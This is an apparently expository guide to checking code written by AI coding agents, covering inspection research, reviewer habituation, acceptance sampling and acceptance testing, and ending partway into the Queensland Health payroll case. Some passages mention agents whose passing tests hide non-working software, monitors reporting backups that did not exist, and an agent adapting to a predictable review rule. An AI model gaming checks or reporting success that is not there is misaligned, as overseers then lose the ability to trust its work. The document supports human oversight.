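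A good first result was also a poor guide to who understood the code. Among the agent users, students with weak and strong backgrounds did about equally well on the first task, but those with stronger backgrounds understood the code better. Careful review seemed to help somewhat. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the quiz, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically. These groups are tiny, and the careful reviewers knew more to begin with. Even so, the careful reviewers scored below the average of the students who had worked without the agent.

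A real client could also ask the agent for the extension. The agent in the study ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by now, and current agents could add a reset button to a simple game without help, so the quiz result seems more important than the extension. A person who cannot say how a program would behave after a small change will also struggle to notice that the agent has made the wrong change. The study covers students and one small task, so it cannot show how large the effect is for experienced engineers.

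In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 working developers tasks in unfamiliar existing code. With an agent, the developers finished in 62% less time than with a chat assistant, but their code was not significantly more correct, and they shifted from actively collaborating to passively supervising. How people use AI probably matters too. In an Anthropic study of 52 mostly junior engineers, those who learned more had asked the AI for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, instead of only having it produce code.

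The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla describe is a partial counterexample. The woman who ran it had no formal training in software, and coding agents built a system she could not have written herself. She did not follow every technical decision, but she tried out each feature in a private copy of the platform and approved every change before it went live. This worked for the pages and procedures she could see, but not for some of the hidden parts. Several monitors reported that steps in the backup process had taken place, without establishing that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nobody received an error. She did not need to understand the code line by line, but she had to learn what each check actually tested.

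### What the research team has to decide

The team's experiment compares methods A and B on 500 trials each. The table lists decisions that the agent will make if the team does not. The rules are examples, and another experiment might need different ones.

| Decision | A rule the team could write | What the agent might do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | | |
| What counts as a trial | A method's first attempt at a problem | Count retries as extra trials |
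| Which problems to use | The same 500 problems for both methods, from a named file | Draw a separate sample for each method |
| How the file marks a missing time | The value −1 means "not measured" | Average −1 in with the real times |
| **Exclusions** | | |
| Timeouts | Count as failures | Drop them |
| Crashes of the test machine | Rerun up to twice, then report as missing | Count them against the method |
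| Unusual values | Keep them all unless the team agrees otherwise | Remove "outliers" |
| **Statistics** | | |
| Main result | Difference in success rate over all 500 problems | Feature whichever measure looks clearest |
| Statistical test | Paired and two-sided | Use a common default |
| When to stop | After 500 problems, whatever the result | Add trials if the result is unclear |

The timeout rule alone determines which method scores higher, but the choice of test can matter almost as much. Suppose timeouts count as failures, so A solves 300 problems and B solves 290. Both solve the same 280 problems, only A solves another 20, only B solves another 10, and neither solves the remaining 190.

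A common test that treats the two sets of results as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.52. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good. But both methods were tested on the same problems, so a paired test is more suitable. It excludes the 470 problems on which the methods agree and gives a probability of about 0.10 that the other 30 would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 by chance. A one-sided version, which counts only splits that favour A, gives 0.049. Many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the same data could support "no clear difference" or "A is significantly better", depending on the test.

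All three calculations run without errors. The one-sided test is defensible only if the team decided, before seeing any results, that it was interested solely in whether A was better. An agent that asked "Should the test be one-sided or two-sided?" would be asking the right question, but the answer would be of little use if nobody on the team knew what depended on the choice.

Before the agent writes any code, the team can ask it to explain each rule back, say how it would handle a few awkward trials, and list any decisions the rules leave open. A stated rule for timeouts can later become a test. Questions like those in Balepur and colleagues' quiz are a reasonable guide to what the team itself must still understand. At least one member should be able to predict, without running the program, how the main figure would change if ten more of B's trials timed out. That person needs to know the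 code that selects the trials and computes the result, which may be a few hundred of the 10,000 lines.

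## Inspection: reading the delivered code

Inspection means looking for defects in software by reading it. Testing means running the software and comparing what it does with what it should do, so a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The research team's program could pass every test even though one line drops timed-out trials, but anyone who reads the code with the rule about timeouts in mind can see that line.

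When a test fails, a programmer still has to trace the failure to its cause, whereas an inspector finds the defect in the code itself. But people read code slowly, and much of the research on inspection is about how to find more defects in the same time.

### From formal inspections to pull requests

Michael Fagan introduced formal software inspection at IBM in the 1970s. His method has fixed steps and roles and usually takes about four people. A moderator, who runs the inspection, first checks that the code is ready, chooses the participants and schedules a meeting. The author explains to the others what the code is for, and each of them then studies it alone. At the meeting, one participant paraphrases the code a few lines at a time while everyone looks for defects. Somebody records each defect, and the group leaves how to fix it until later. The author then repairs the code, and the moderator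 checks the repairs and decides whether the code needs another inspection.

Today, reviewers usually read a pull request's diff in a web tool when they have time, without a meeting or assigned roles. Besides finding defects, they may aim to spread knowledge through the team, train newcomers and control what enters the code base, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Their comments tend to be brief. In the public agent pull requests examined in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), the median human comment on a line of code was 11 words, and about a quarter had five words or fewer.

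Most of the evidence that reading code catches a large share of defects comes from formal inspections, so it may not apply to a reviewer who skims a diff between other tasks.

### How many readers a piece of code needs

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the inspection method on a live project. Developers at Lucent Technologies, an American maker of telephone equipment, were writing a compiler with more than 55,000 lines of new code. Over 18 months they held 88 inspections, each of about 300 lines. The researchers drew the readers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also randomly assigned each inspection one or two teams, with one, two or four readers per team. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

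The paper's abstract reports that none of this significantly affected how many defects the inspections found. In the detailed results, however, single readers found fewer defects than teams of two or four, which did equally well, and the researchers stopped using single readers after seven inspections. Those seven came fairly early in the project, when inspections of every kind were finding more defects, so the comparison may understate how much worse single readers did. Two small teams did no better than one team with the same total number of readers. For two-person teams, making the author repair the code between the two inspections doubled the typical wait from 10 working days to 20, though this is based on only four cases.

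Four readers did no better than two, which is odd because readers of the same code rarely found the same defects. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams dismissed more suspected defects at the meeting, some of which may have been real. Little overlap usually suggests that many defects remain, but it could also mean that the readers were good at noticing different kinds of defects. The researchers did not know how many defects the code contained, so they could compare the methods but not calculate what share of the defects each one caught.

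Only 13% of the issues that readers noted while preparing were true defects. Many of the others concerned style or ease of maintenance, and about half were false alarms. The meetings were hard to schedule but produced about 30% of the defects found. Earlier studies had put that share at 5% and 25%, so the value of a meeting is uncertain. Ordinary pull-request review has no meeting and so loses whatever value one would add.

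For the research team, the Lucent results favour two readers over one. However, in the GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 40% of agent pull requests had only one human reader, the developer who had set the agent to work.

### Giving each reader a job

Porter and colleagues concluded that better ways of reading would probably help more than reorganising the process. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, tested one such method with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. In perspective-based reading, each reader examines the code from the point of view of someone who will depend on it, and has to produce something while reading.

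The developers worked in pairs. One partner, the "code analyst", wrote down what each function did and compared this description with the specification. The other, the tester, invented test cases, worked through the code by hand and checked whether the answers were right. Each pair also inspected a different piece of code with a conventional checklist of 27 questions, such as whether the code declares every variable before using it.

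The researchers ran the comparison three times, with 20 developers each time. Pairs found more defects with perspective-based reading in every run, although in one run the difference could easily have been due to chance. The combined effect was large by the usual conventions. On average, pairs found between 58% and 78% of the known defects, depending on the run and the method. Perspective-based reading also took less time per defect, and the developers felt they understood the code better.

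These percentages are more informative than the Lucent figures because the researchers knew most of the defects in advance. Someone familiar with the code had planted them, choosing faults of the kind that testing usually finds. But the developers had a specification that the researchers treated as error-free, which few clients have. The study did not include ordinary unguided reading, so it does not show how much either method improves on what most reviewers do. The checklist was the easiest method to use for 57% of the developers, against 18% for perspective-based reading, so people may not keep using the better method unless someone insists on it.

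The research team could apply both perspectives to its analysis code. The analyst would describe the code as "removes trials with no recorded outcome", compare that with the team's rule that timeouts count as failures, and see the conflict. The tester would invent a trial that times out, follow it through the program and find that it is left out of the success rate. Asking a general question about undeclared variables would not expose this error. Both perspectives depend on the team having written the rule down.

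At Lucent and Bosch, the people who read the code worked for the same company as the people who wrote it. There is much less evidence from outsourced projects. Huzooree and Devi Ramdoo tried inspection on one outsourced project and judged it by how the process went and what the participants thought (*Evaluation of Code Inspection on an Outsourced Software Project in Mauritius*, 2015). A trial like this may show that inspection is practical in an outsourced project, but it hardly shows how many defects inspection catches.

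The Lucent and Bosch studies also concern honest mistakes, or imitations of them. A 78% catch rate for such defects is weak evidence of how often inspection would catch code that its author has deliberately hidden.

### The cheapest reading speed

Reading code slowly catches more defects but costs more. In *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, McCann (2004) calculates the reading speed that minimises the combined cost of inspection and testing. McCann was an engineer at the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose project data were confidential, so the published data are simulated, with the same characteristics as the real project's data.

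The model uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in McCann's example |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reading speed, in lines per hour of preparation | To be chosen |
| D | Total inspection labour for each hour of preparation, including the meeting | 4 hours |
| I | Defects per line | 0.04 |
| m | Share of defects missed for each extra line per hour of reading speed | 0.00075 |
| T | Net labour saved by catching a defect in inspection instead of testing | 16 hours |

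T is 16 because a defect takes 20 hours to find and fix in testing, but only 4 to fix after an inspection.

Suppose the program has S lines. Preparation takes S/R hours, so the whole inspection takes D × S/R. The code contains I × S defects. The readers miss a share m × R of them, and each missed defect costs an extra T hours later. The part of the total cost that depends on reading speed is therefore

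cost = (D × S / R) + (T × I × S × m × R)

Faster reading makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

−(D × S / R²) + (T × I × S × m) = 0

S cancels out, so the best speed does not depend on the length of the program:

R* = √(D / (T × I × m))

With McCann's values, R* is about 91 lines per hour. At that speed, readers miss about 7% of the defects. The research team's 10,000 lines would take about 110 hours of preparation and 440 hours of inspection labour in all, excluding repairs and the two hours of fixed overhead that McCann allows for each inspection. At 0.04 defects per line, the program would contain 400 defects, of which about 27 would reach testing.

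Lucent's inspections took about 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, or 220 hours for a program of this size. That is half of McCann's figure but more than ten times the 17 hours the team would need for GitHub's ten-minute routine.

In McCann's example, a team that reads a 600-line package at 300 lines per hour instead of 91 saves about 18 hours of inspection but adds about 60 hours of later work, for a net loss of 42 hours. GitHub's routine allows ten minutes for a 100-line pull request, or 600 lines per hour, and at that rate the model predicts a catch rate of 55%. The model is for formal inspection teams, so this figure is only a rough guide for one person following a short routine, and it is probably too high.

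Coding agents could change several of the model's values. An agent can often trace a failing test to its cause and repair the code in minutes, so late repairs would take less time. If this cut T from 16 hours to 4, the best speed would double. The table shows this case and two others in which one value is four times as large as in McCann's example.

| Assumption | Cheapest speed, lines per hour | Defects caught | Inspection labour for 10,000 lines |
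|---|---|---|---|
| McCann's values | 91 | 93% | 440 hours |
| Late repairs are cheap (T = 4) | 183 | 86% | 220 hours |
| Late repairs are expensive (T = 64) | 46 | 97% | 880 hours |
| Defects are harder to notice at speed (m = 0.003) | 46 | 86% | 880 hours |

If agents wrote code with a quarter as many defects per line, reviewers would read faster and catch a smaller share of them, as in the second row. But far fewer defects would escape in total, because there would be fewer to begin with.

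The case for faster reading depends on testing to find what the readers miss. McCann's defect rate, and so the 93%, leaves out defects that nobody ever finds. In the research team's program, a crash while drawing a figure fits the second row, because the agent will see it and repair it. The dropped timeouts do not fit that row, because no test fails. If another researcher notices the problem after publication, dealing with it could take far more than 64 hours of work. It would make sense for the team to read the plotting code quickly and the analysis code very slowly, whoever wrote them.

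The model is also weak because it assumes that the share of missed defects rises linearly with reading speed, and its slope comes from a single project. Agents' code seems more likely to change that slope than any other value in the model.

### When an agent wrote the code

Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used AI models to label the arguments in them, and built a theory of how agents affect code review. A recurring complaint is that agents' code looks tidy and professional even when it is wrong. Reviewers relax when they see it, and some writers describe senior engineers approving neat code with subtle bugs. Other reviewers have become more suspicious as a result, and read agents' code as they would the work of an overconfident junior colleague. These are opinions, and the researchers offer their theory for others to test.

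The complaint is plausible, though. Vague names or tangled logic often show a reviewer of human code where the author was struggling, so the reviewer can slow down there. If an agent writes its mistakes as neatly as everything else, the reviewer loses that clue. In McCann's model, this would mean a larger m, as in the last row of the table. The reviewer would have to read half as fast and would still miss twice as many defects.

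A reviewer of an agent's code also has no author to consult. Fagan's method begins with the author explaining the code, and at Lucent the author attended the meeting and compiled the list of defects. Porter and colleagues relied on the code's authors to decide which issues were real, because an author understood an issue better after trying to repair it. In writing collected by Agarwal and colleagues, some developers say they have to reconstruct what an agent's code was meant to do before they can judge it, which is slow and tiring.

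The lack of an author affects perspective-based reading less, because the reader compares the code with a specification instead of the author's intentions. The reader can judge whether the agent made a decision correctly if the specification covers it. Otherwise, the reader can only notice that the agent made a choice and ask the team whether it is acceptable. The trajectory may show how the agent arrived at the choice.

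Agents remove one delay from inspection, the wait for the author to make repairs. At Lucent, the median time from the request for an inspection to the last repair was 21 working days, partly because authors put off repairs until they had a quiet week. An agent can start on repairs at once, so the time an inspection takes would depend mainly on the readers.

### The code around the change

A reviewer may also need to know the existing code. Farrag (2026) found in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. One reviewer wrote only that the agent should use a helper function that already existed in another file. The automatic method for detecting such references missed many of them, so the true share is probably nearer 10%.

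The odds that a comment named something outside the change rose by about 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between human and agent pull requests. So reviewers seem to need to know the surrounding code whoever wrote the change. The comments cannot show how often reviewers lacked knowledge of existing code that they should have had.

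The research team may be worse off than most of these reviewers because it wrote none of the surrounding code. By the ninetieth pull request, there will be about 8,900 lines of earlier code that the team knows only from reviewing them.

Suppose pull request 12 adds a function that reads the measured times from a file and correctly treats −1 as "not measured". Pull request 70 adds a figure, and for it the agent writes a second function that reads the same file but averages the −1s in with the real times. The 100 lines of pull request 70 look correct on their own. To catch the mistake, a reader has to remember the first function, search for other code that reads the file, or know the rule about −1 and check that the new code follows it. GitHub's routine includes a search for duplicated code, which would be worth a few minutes here.

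### Reviewers who get used to an agent

Reviewers may judge agents' pull requests differently as they review more of them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on public GitHub projects in 2025. They compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

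The reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, a drop of 22%. Those whose approval rates rose most were generally those whose comments fell most. The typical time before a review arrived grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to pull requests waiting in a queue.

The researchers think that reviewers were probably becoming less careful out of habit. The main alternative is that the agents improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. All four main agents in the study were updated during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Approvals rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the date once the researchers allowed for that experience. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*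 reports that the pattern also survives an adjustment for the size of the change. This counts somewhat against the idea that better agents explain the trend, but reviewers gain experience over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise over the same period, which rules out a general loosening of standards but fits either explanation.

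Agarwal and colleagues note that, in contrast, the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell sharply in their own data by early 2026. The two findings can both be true, because more pull requests may now get a human reader while each reader looks less closely. Neither study counted the defects that reviewers missed, which is the figure a client most needs.

Tiredness may add to the effect of habit. One developer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues found reading AI-generated code for a few hours more draining than writing code for twice as long. Lucent's developers generally kept preparation to two hours and 300 lines at a time. With the same two-hour limit and McCann's speed, the research team's 110 hours of preparation would take 55 sittings. The agent may have written the program in a day, but a single reader doing one sitting every working day would need 11 weeks to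 prepare.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look after someone has approved many changes in a row. In a team of two or three people, the readers could at least swap the analyst's and tester's jobs about every ten pull requests. They could also borrow a technique from the Bosch study and plant a few known faults in a copy of the code. If a reader catches four out of five in the first week but only two out of five in the sixth, the team has a reason to slow down, even if nobody reports being bored.

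## Deciding how much of the code to read

Reading the research team's whole program at McCann's pace would take one person about 11 weeks. Most clients facing that much work will read some of the code and accept the rest unread, so they have to decide which changes to read and what they can conclude about the others. Buyers of manufactured goods have long had the same problem, and many use a method called acceptance sampling.

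### Sampling a delivery of goods

Dodge and Romig worked on acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and later published tables for it. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards institute NIST, describes how the military applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but shipping them untested could be disastrous in battle.

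The buyer treats each delivery as a lot, meaning a quantity of items made under uniform conditions. It draws a random sample from the lot, tests those items and counts the defective ones. If the count is no higher than an agreed acceptance number, the buyer accepts the whole lot. Otherwise it sends the lot back. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the chance that a lot passes:

P(accept) = sum, for i from 0 to c, of [C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n)]

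Here N is the number of items in the lot, D the number of defective ones, n the sample size and c the acceptance number. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term in the sum is the chance that the sample contains exactly i defective items.

A small sample is enough when the buyer only needs to tell good lots from very bad ones. In one of the chapter's examples, a buyer tests 51 items from a lot of 500 and accepts the lot if at most five are defective. A lot with 5% defective items passes about 96% of the time, and a lot with 15% passes about 20% of the time. To be equally strict with a lot that has 8% defective items, the buyer has to test 226 items, nearly half the lot.

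### Two bad changes in a hundred

Suppose the research team treats its program as a lot of 100 changes, two of which are seriously wrong. It sets the acceptance number at zero, so it will read all 100 if it finds a single bad change in its sample. It then reads 20 changes chosen at random.

The first bad change is among the 80 unread ones with probability 80/100. If it is, the second is among the other 79 unread changes with probability 79/99. The chance of missing both is therefore

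(80/100) × (79/99) = 0.64

and the team finds at least one bad change only 36% of the time. To find at least one 95% of the time, it has to read n changes, where

((100 − n)/100) × ((99 − n)/99) ≤ 0.05

With 77 changes the left side is 5.1%, and with 78 it is 4.7%, so the team must read 78.

| Changes read at random | Chance of finding at least one bad change | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
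| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 20 | 36% | 4% |
| 50 | 75% | 25% |
| 78 | 95% | 61% |
| 90 | 99% | 81% |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every bad change they read. If the reader catches only 55% of them, as McCann's model predicts at the pace of GitHub's routine, they would find at least one bad change 21% of the time by reading a sample of 20, and only 80% of the time by reading all 100.

### Skipping deliveries after a good run

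A buyer who receives one lot after another can also skip inspecting some of them. Dodge introduced this idea in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In a common version, the buyer samples every lot until a set number in a row have passed, and then samples each lot with a fixed probability. If a lot fails, the buyer goes back to sampling every lot.

DLA Troop Support, which buys rations for the American armed forces, sets out detailed rules for inspecting only some lots of a product in *Procedures for Alternative Skip-Lot End-Item Inspection Requirements* (2020). A product qualifies after at least six months of steady production and ten accepted lots in a row. The government inspector then checks one lot in four, chosen at random. The contractor must not know which lots the inspector will check until it has offered them for inspection. After a year without a failure, the rate drops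 to one in six. If a lot fails, the inspector goes back to checking every lot for the requirements it failed, and the product needs five accepted lots in a row to qualify again. The contractor normally still inspects every lot itself throughout.

New products do not qualify, and neither do examinations of food pouches that cover critical defects. The contractor must report changes in its manufacturing method and significant changes in staff. A client who adapted these rules to a coding agent would probably treat a new version of the model as a change in manufacturing method, and would never skip reading the code that computes the main result.

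Skip-lot rules work when recent deliveries are a good guide to the next one. Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated two such methods for ammunition, one of them their own. When quality was steady and acceptable, skipping cut testing by between 51% and 87%, and there were no bad lots to miss. When quality drifted, skipping raised the share of bad lots that got through from 16% to between 17% and 20%. When quality varied erratically from lot to lot, skipping raised that share from 30% to between 55% and 85%.

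Agents probably resemble the erratic case more than the drifting one. They have no parts that wear out, and whether a change is right may depend more on the task than on whether the last change was right. A short run of good changes is also weak evidence that the rest are good. If two of the team's 100 changes were bad, the first ten would all be good 81% of the time.

### Why a program is not like a box of bolts

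It is unclear how often software clients used formal acceptance sampling. *Attribute Sampling Plans* applies the method to billing records and maintenance work as well as physical goods. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (1993) required outside developers to follow a formal inspection procedure if their contracts called for it, but let the managers of each programme or project decide whether to use the standard. In any case, software fits the assumptions of acceptance sampling badly.

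The items in a lot are supposed to be alike, but one of the team's 100 changes might set the colours in the figures while another determines which trials are counted. The odds in the table still hold, because they depend only on the team choosing changes at random. But acceptance sampling controls the share of defective items, which is a poor measure of how wrong the program's results are.

One faulty change can also invalidate the whole result. A buyer with 500 bolts, 5% of them defective, can throw away 25 and use the other 475. But if one code change drops the trials that timed out, the team can't discard that change's share of the result and publish the other 99%. The team therefore needs a large sample and an acceptance number of zero, meaning that it rejects the whole batch if it finds any fault in the sample.

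Later changes also build on earlier ones. If 30 changes use the function from pull request 12 that reads the measured times, and that function is wrong, all 30 will produce wrong numbers even though their own code is sound. A change that was right when the team read it can also be wrong a week later because pull request 85 altered something it relied on. Repairing pull request 12 may mean checking everything that depends on it, whereas a faulty bolt can be replaced without affecting the others.

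Inspecting code does have two advantages over inspecting bolts and bullets. If a fault spreads, people reading later changes have more chances to notice it. Reading code also doesn't use it up, so the team can read the important parts twice.

### Choosing by risk, with some random checks

Instead of reading a random sample, the research team could read the changes where a fault is most likely or would do the most harm. They might pick the 20 changes to the code that selects trials, records outcomes and computes the statistics. Suppose each of the two bad changes has an 80% chance of being among those 20, independently of the other. The team would then find at least one bad change 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a random 20.

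The weak point is the 80%, which is only a guess. If the team is wrong about where serious faults occur, its rule could do no better than chance. Reading the 20 risky changes cannot reveal this, because the faults the rule misses are all in the other 80 changes. For example, a plotting change could omit the timeouts from the main figure even though the statistics are correct.

Reading a random sample of the other 80 changes gives the team some evidence about them, but for a single program, a small sample can rule out only a very high rate of faults. If 19 of the 80 changes were seriously wrong, the team would still find nothing wrong in a random sample of ten about 5% of the time.

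The evidence builds up if the team commissions many programs. After ten similar programs, it would have read 100 randomly chosen low-risk changes. If all were sound, the team could be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of such changes are seriously wrong, provided that neither the agent nor the kind of work had changed much. A 3% rate would still mean about two bad changes among the 80 in each program. Finding a fault in the random sample would be more useful than a clean result, because it would show what kind of change to add to the risky list.

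Random checks also help against an author who adapts to the checking, since a fixed rule about what to read is easy to predict. If the team keeps its rule in the agent's project instructions, the agent can read it. The team can keep the agent from knowing which changes will be checked by choosing them at random after the agent has delivered them, as the ration inspectors do.

### What reviewers of agents' code do now

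On public projects, most agent pull requests have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset first released in 2025. About 61% had no recorded review, and only AI agents had reviewed another 23%, so about 84% had no recorded human review.

Duma and colleagues caution that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so a missing record does not prove that nobody read it. Coverage was similarly low for human pull requests. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by humans. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

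The 84% figure from AIDev seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that only about 14% of merged agent pull requests lacked human review by early 2026. But they counted only merged pull requests, and the share without review was falling quickly over the period they studied, so the AIDev figure may partly reflect earlier habits.

Whatever the true share, the reviewed changes are not a random sample. People presumably read the changes that look important or that arrive when they have time. A project therefore cannot use the faults it finds in reviewed changes to estimate how many there are in the unreviewed changes.

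Reviewers say they vary their scrutiny with the kind of change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and asked how likely each would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed CI. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Human author | AI author |
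|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 80% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The kind of change made more difference than whether the author was a human or an AI. The gap between human and AI authors was largest for restructuring, where the author claims that the program behaves as before and the automatic tests may not reveal a change in behavior. The gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently. The figure for new tests is worrying if people also read new tests less carefully, because an agent's tests can be based on the same wrong assumption as its code.

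Many respondents also set conditions for starting a review. About two-thirds wanted an AI-authored pull request to pass CI or tests first, and 57% wanted a clear description. The most common reasons for putting off or skipping a review were a vague description (65%), a very large change that nobody had broken up (51%) and missing tests (51%). Only 13% said they left AI-authored pull requests until last.

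These conditions protect reviewers' time. Respondents generally thought it fair to be stricter when a submitter had left explaining and testing to the reviewer, but they did not think AI authorship alone justified this. This distinction matters more on open projects, where a newcomer may be learning by contributing, than to a team that commissioned the agent itself. The conditions also do little to help reviewers identify dangerous changes, since an agent can easily supply a clear description, a small diff and passing tests for a change that drops the timeouts.

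Software that sorts pull requests automatically has a similar weakness. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. They trained models to predict whether a project would merge a pull request, how many review comments it would attract and how long the merge would take. The models' inputs were details available when the pull request opened, such as the length of its description, the number of lines changed and the project's popularity.

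The best model correctly predicted whether a pull request would be merged 92.0% of the time, but always guessing "merged" was right 91.8% of the time. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the model did rank the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Effort was also hard to predict. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge.

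Pansuriya and colleagues recommend such models only as an aid to deciding what to review first. Reviewers later rejected some pull requests with clear titles and small diffs because of faults in what the code did. The models did not analyse the meaning of the code, though better ones might. The more basic problem for a client is that the models predict what reviewers will do, so a change that reviewers wrongly accept without comment counts as easy, even though a risk rule should pick it out.

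### Reading again after the merge

A client can also review code again after accepting it. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large technology company had experts from other divisions read code that had already passed review and testing. In seven rounds between 2019 and 2021, the experts covered about 2.5 million lines and recorded 3,292 defects. They classed 527 of these as major, including function failures and security holes.

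That is about one major defect per 4,700 lines, or two in a program the size of the research team's. The rate is only a rough guide to other code. Managers chose the projects, often because they were prone to problems, newly deployed, outsourced or central to the business, so ordinary code may have fewer major defects. But the inspectors must have missed some, because each round had 20 inspectors and lasted about two weeks, or roughly 18,000 lines per person, and several had little time to spare from their normal work.

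Only 193 of the defects were faults in the program's logic. One engineer explained that inspectors found such faults hard to see because they knew little about each project's background. Dropping the timeouts is a fault of this kind, so the research team should do at least some of the second reading itself. The team would also avoid the disputes that arose at the company, where developers often contested serious findings because their division was under pressure to do well in the evaluation, and some inspectors turned to criticising style instead.

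A second reading suits the research team because the deadline that matters most to it is publication, not the merge. By then the program is finished, so no later change can invalidate the team's checks. The team can start from the main figure and trace each number back to the raw data, reading the code that matters most, whichever pull requests it came from. If the team finds a fault in the analysis, the agent can fix the code and rerun it. But somebody should read the code that runs the trials before the first trial, because if it fails to record something the analysis needs, the team may have to repeat the experiment.

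## Acceptance testing

In an acceptance test, the client or its representative chooses what to try on the delivered software and what counts as a pass. Programmers also test their own code as they work, mostly to find mistakes in individual pieces, but they base those tests on the same assumptions as the code, as the agent did with the dropped timeouts.

An author's tests can also miss much simpler failures. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes an agent that built a service for trying out trading strategies on past data. All 38 of the service's unit tests passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. It accepted jobs, but every job failed immediately because the agent had never connected the parts that supply prices and fees. An acceptance test that submitted a single job would have exposed the failure.

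### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether the supplier built the software as specified, while validation means checking whether it does what the client needs. The results differ when the specification is wrong or incomplete.

Suppose the research team's specification counts any trial longer than 60 seconds as a failure. The program applies this rule correctly, so it passes verification. But if method B's trials ran on a slower computer, some of them timed out because of the computer rather than the method. The program then fails validation, because the team wanted to compare the methods.

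Suppliers have good reason to prefer verification, since they can only price and plan for requirements the client has stated. Clients care more about validation, because they have to use the result. This difference can lead to expensive disputes about whether a fix corrects the supplier's mistake or counts as a new request.

### How contracts use acceptance tests

A contract normally sets the acceptance criteria before the supplier delivers anything. It also sets a test period, during which the client tries the software and reports faults. The two sides grade each fault by severity, because few large programs are free of faults and a minor one, such as a spelling mistake, should not delay a payroll system. The table summarises the severity classes used for a payroll system in Queensland, Australia.

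| Severity | Meaning | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Showstopper | The software or a function does not work at all, and testing cannot continue | Immediately |
| 2. Major | A major function does not work, or pay is incorrect | As a high priority |
| 3. Minor | A small part does not work, but users have a way round it | Before release, or under an agreed plan |
| 4. Cosmetic | Spelling, alignment or similar | When practicable |

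The pass mark usually depends on the severity classes of the faults. The UK government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023), part of a model contract for services, treats faults of severity 1 and 2 as "material". Another UK government testing schedule lets the test plan set a maximum number of less serious faults for each project milestone.

If the software passes, the client issues a certificate. Under the UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 13 (Implementation Plan and Testing)*, the certificate triggers payment for that milestone. If the software fails, the supplier typically has to repair and resubmit it, and the client withholds payment in the meantime. After repeated failures, many contracts let the client reject the software or end the contract.

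A supplier can remain responsible for its software after the client issues a certificate. Under the UK government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2024), the client can still reject the software later, and the supplier remains responsible for making it suitable for the service. This protects the client against defects that acceptance testing misses, since a test covers only some of the situations the software will encounter.

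### The Queensland Health payroll system

The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry's *Report* (2013), by the retired judge Richard Chesterman, describes how an interim payroll system went into use despite a clear warning in its acceptance test results. Queensland Health, the state's public health service, had 78,000 staff and needed to replace LATTICE, a payroll system that its vendor no longer supported. IBM was the main contractor for the interim replacement.

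A specialist firm, K. J. Ross & Associates, ran the tests in four phases from January 2009 to January 2010. The original criteria required both sides to resolve every severity 1 or 2 fault before a phase could start, and again before the software could pass. In the last phase alone, the testers found 1,007 faults, including 14 showstoppers and 805 major faults. The test manager, Brett Cowan, thought about 20% of reported faults were false or duplicates, which still left a very large number.

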